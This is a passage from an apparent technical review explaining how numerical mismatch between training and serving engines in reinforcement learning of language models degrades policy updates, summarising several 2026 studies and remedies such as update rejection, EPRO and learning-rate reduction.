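For d = 1, the ratio is 1.86 when p is 0.5 but only 1.02 when p is 0.99, so the same numerical disagreement matters most when the prediction is uncertain. In ordinary models, d stays close to zero. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and d is occasionally very large because a tiny difference can make the engines use different subnetworks.

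A mismatch between the training and serving engines does more harm during training than a single perturbation of a finished policy would, because it biases successive updates. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates this effect with a serving engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly. When vLLM was the serving engine, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters improved for 280 steps, and then its reward on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching engine, the reward reached 0.534. In another test, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update when the engines differed, and none did when they matched.

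Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, break the effect of an update into three parts. If π is the policy in the training engine and μ the same weights in the serving engine, then

$$J(\mu')-J(\mu) = \big[J(\mu')-J(\pi')\big] + \big[J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]$$

where a prime marks the policy after the update. For example, success in the training engine might rise from 52 to 56 percent while success in the serving engine falls from 50 to 49 percent. Users would then get a worse agent from an update that looked like an improvement. Liang and colleagues estimate the first term after each update and undo the update if the estimate is too low, much as CVaR rejection does for simulated robots.

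*EPRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the served policy between synchronizations by adding the training engine's changes to the last known output of the serving engine. It allows smaller updates when the prediction is less certain. On a model with four billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests to 36.7 percent, from 33.7 percent for the best alternative tested. A simpler remedy is to reduce the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, a change that *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats as an early warning. It reports that reducing the rate also keeps the mismatch between the two engines small, and concludes that this mismatch grows as training proceeds rather than being a fixed numerical error.

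An evaluator can measure the effect on a finished agent by running the same checkpoint in both engines on the same tasks. The WebShop and ALFWorld results all come from vLLM, including those for unperturbed agents. The 57.0 percent success rate is therefore that of a served policy and reflects any loss from the change of software, while noise, pruning and rounding cause further losses.
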